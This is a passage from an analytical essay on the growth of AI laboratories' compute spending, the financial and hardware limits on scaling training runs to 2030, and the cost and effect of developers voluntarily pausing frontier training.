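The laboratories' spending had not visibly slowed by November 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. The article on lead times had put OpenAI's growth at 2.2x in 2025, so growth seems to have sped up since then. The computing capacity of the world's largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, close to the trend in Nesov's table.

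Final training runs take only a small part of a company's compute spending. At OpenAI in 2024, they took 7%. At that share, Anthropic would be spending almost $3 billion a year on them, which fits the 2026 Report's range of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. A company that spent 7% of its compute budget on a $335 billion run would need a budget of almost $5 trillion a year. If the run took a quarter of the budget, the company would still need $1.3 trillion a year.

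The laboratories cannot keep growing at their current rate until 2030. If Anthropic's compute bill kept growing 4x a year, it would reach $640 billion a year by late 2028 and $10 trillion by late 2030. The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Hardware is getting about 1.4x cheaper each year, so total spending on chips has probably grown about 1.8x a year.

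OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry. If their compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 2.5x, they would be using all of it by about 2028. This calculation does not depend on investors losing confidence, but it gives almost the same date as Nesov's argument and OpenAI's projections.

Events outside the industry could also reduce the supply of money. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment from the Gulf states and slow the building of data centres, but probably wouldn't derail the expansion of AI.

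### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose not to scale up when they have enough money and chips, and in 2026 some of them paused frontier training on safety grounds. Pauses and shortages both slow the growth of training compute, so slower growth in 2026 would not by itself be evidence that developers had reached a physical or financial limit. The editions' chapters on future capabilities mention regulation and policy decisions as possible influences on scaling, but they do not discuss voluntary pauses.

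A short pause in training would have little effect on the size of the largest runs in 2030. If the largest run grows 5x a year and a pause delays all later runs by two months, the largest run at any later date is about 24% smaller than it would have been. The effect could be smaller still, because factories would keep making chips and builders would keep working on data centres during the pause, so a developer that resumed training could use the larger system it would have had anyway. To change the size of runs in 2030 by much, developers would have to hold back for a year or more, or stop ordering hardware.

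Pausing training is expensive. A new $25 billion training system loses about $1.3 billion of its value in two months, by the method of Cottier and colleagues, though a company can recover much of that loss by using the chips to serve customers during the pause. The greater risk for a company that pauses alone is that competitors release better models first and take the revenue that would have paid for its next system.

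Pausing the growth of compute would also slow progress in algorithms, but only gradually. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two to three years to halve, partly because they would learn to make better use of what they already had.
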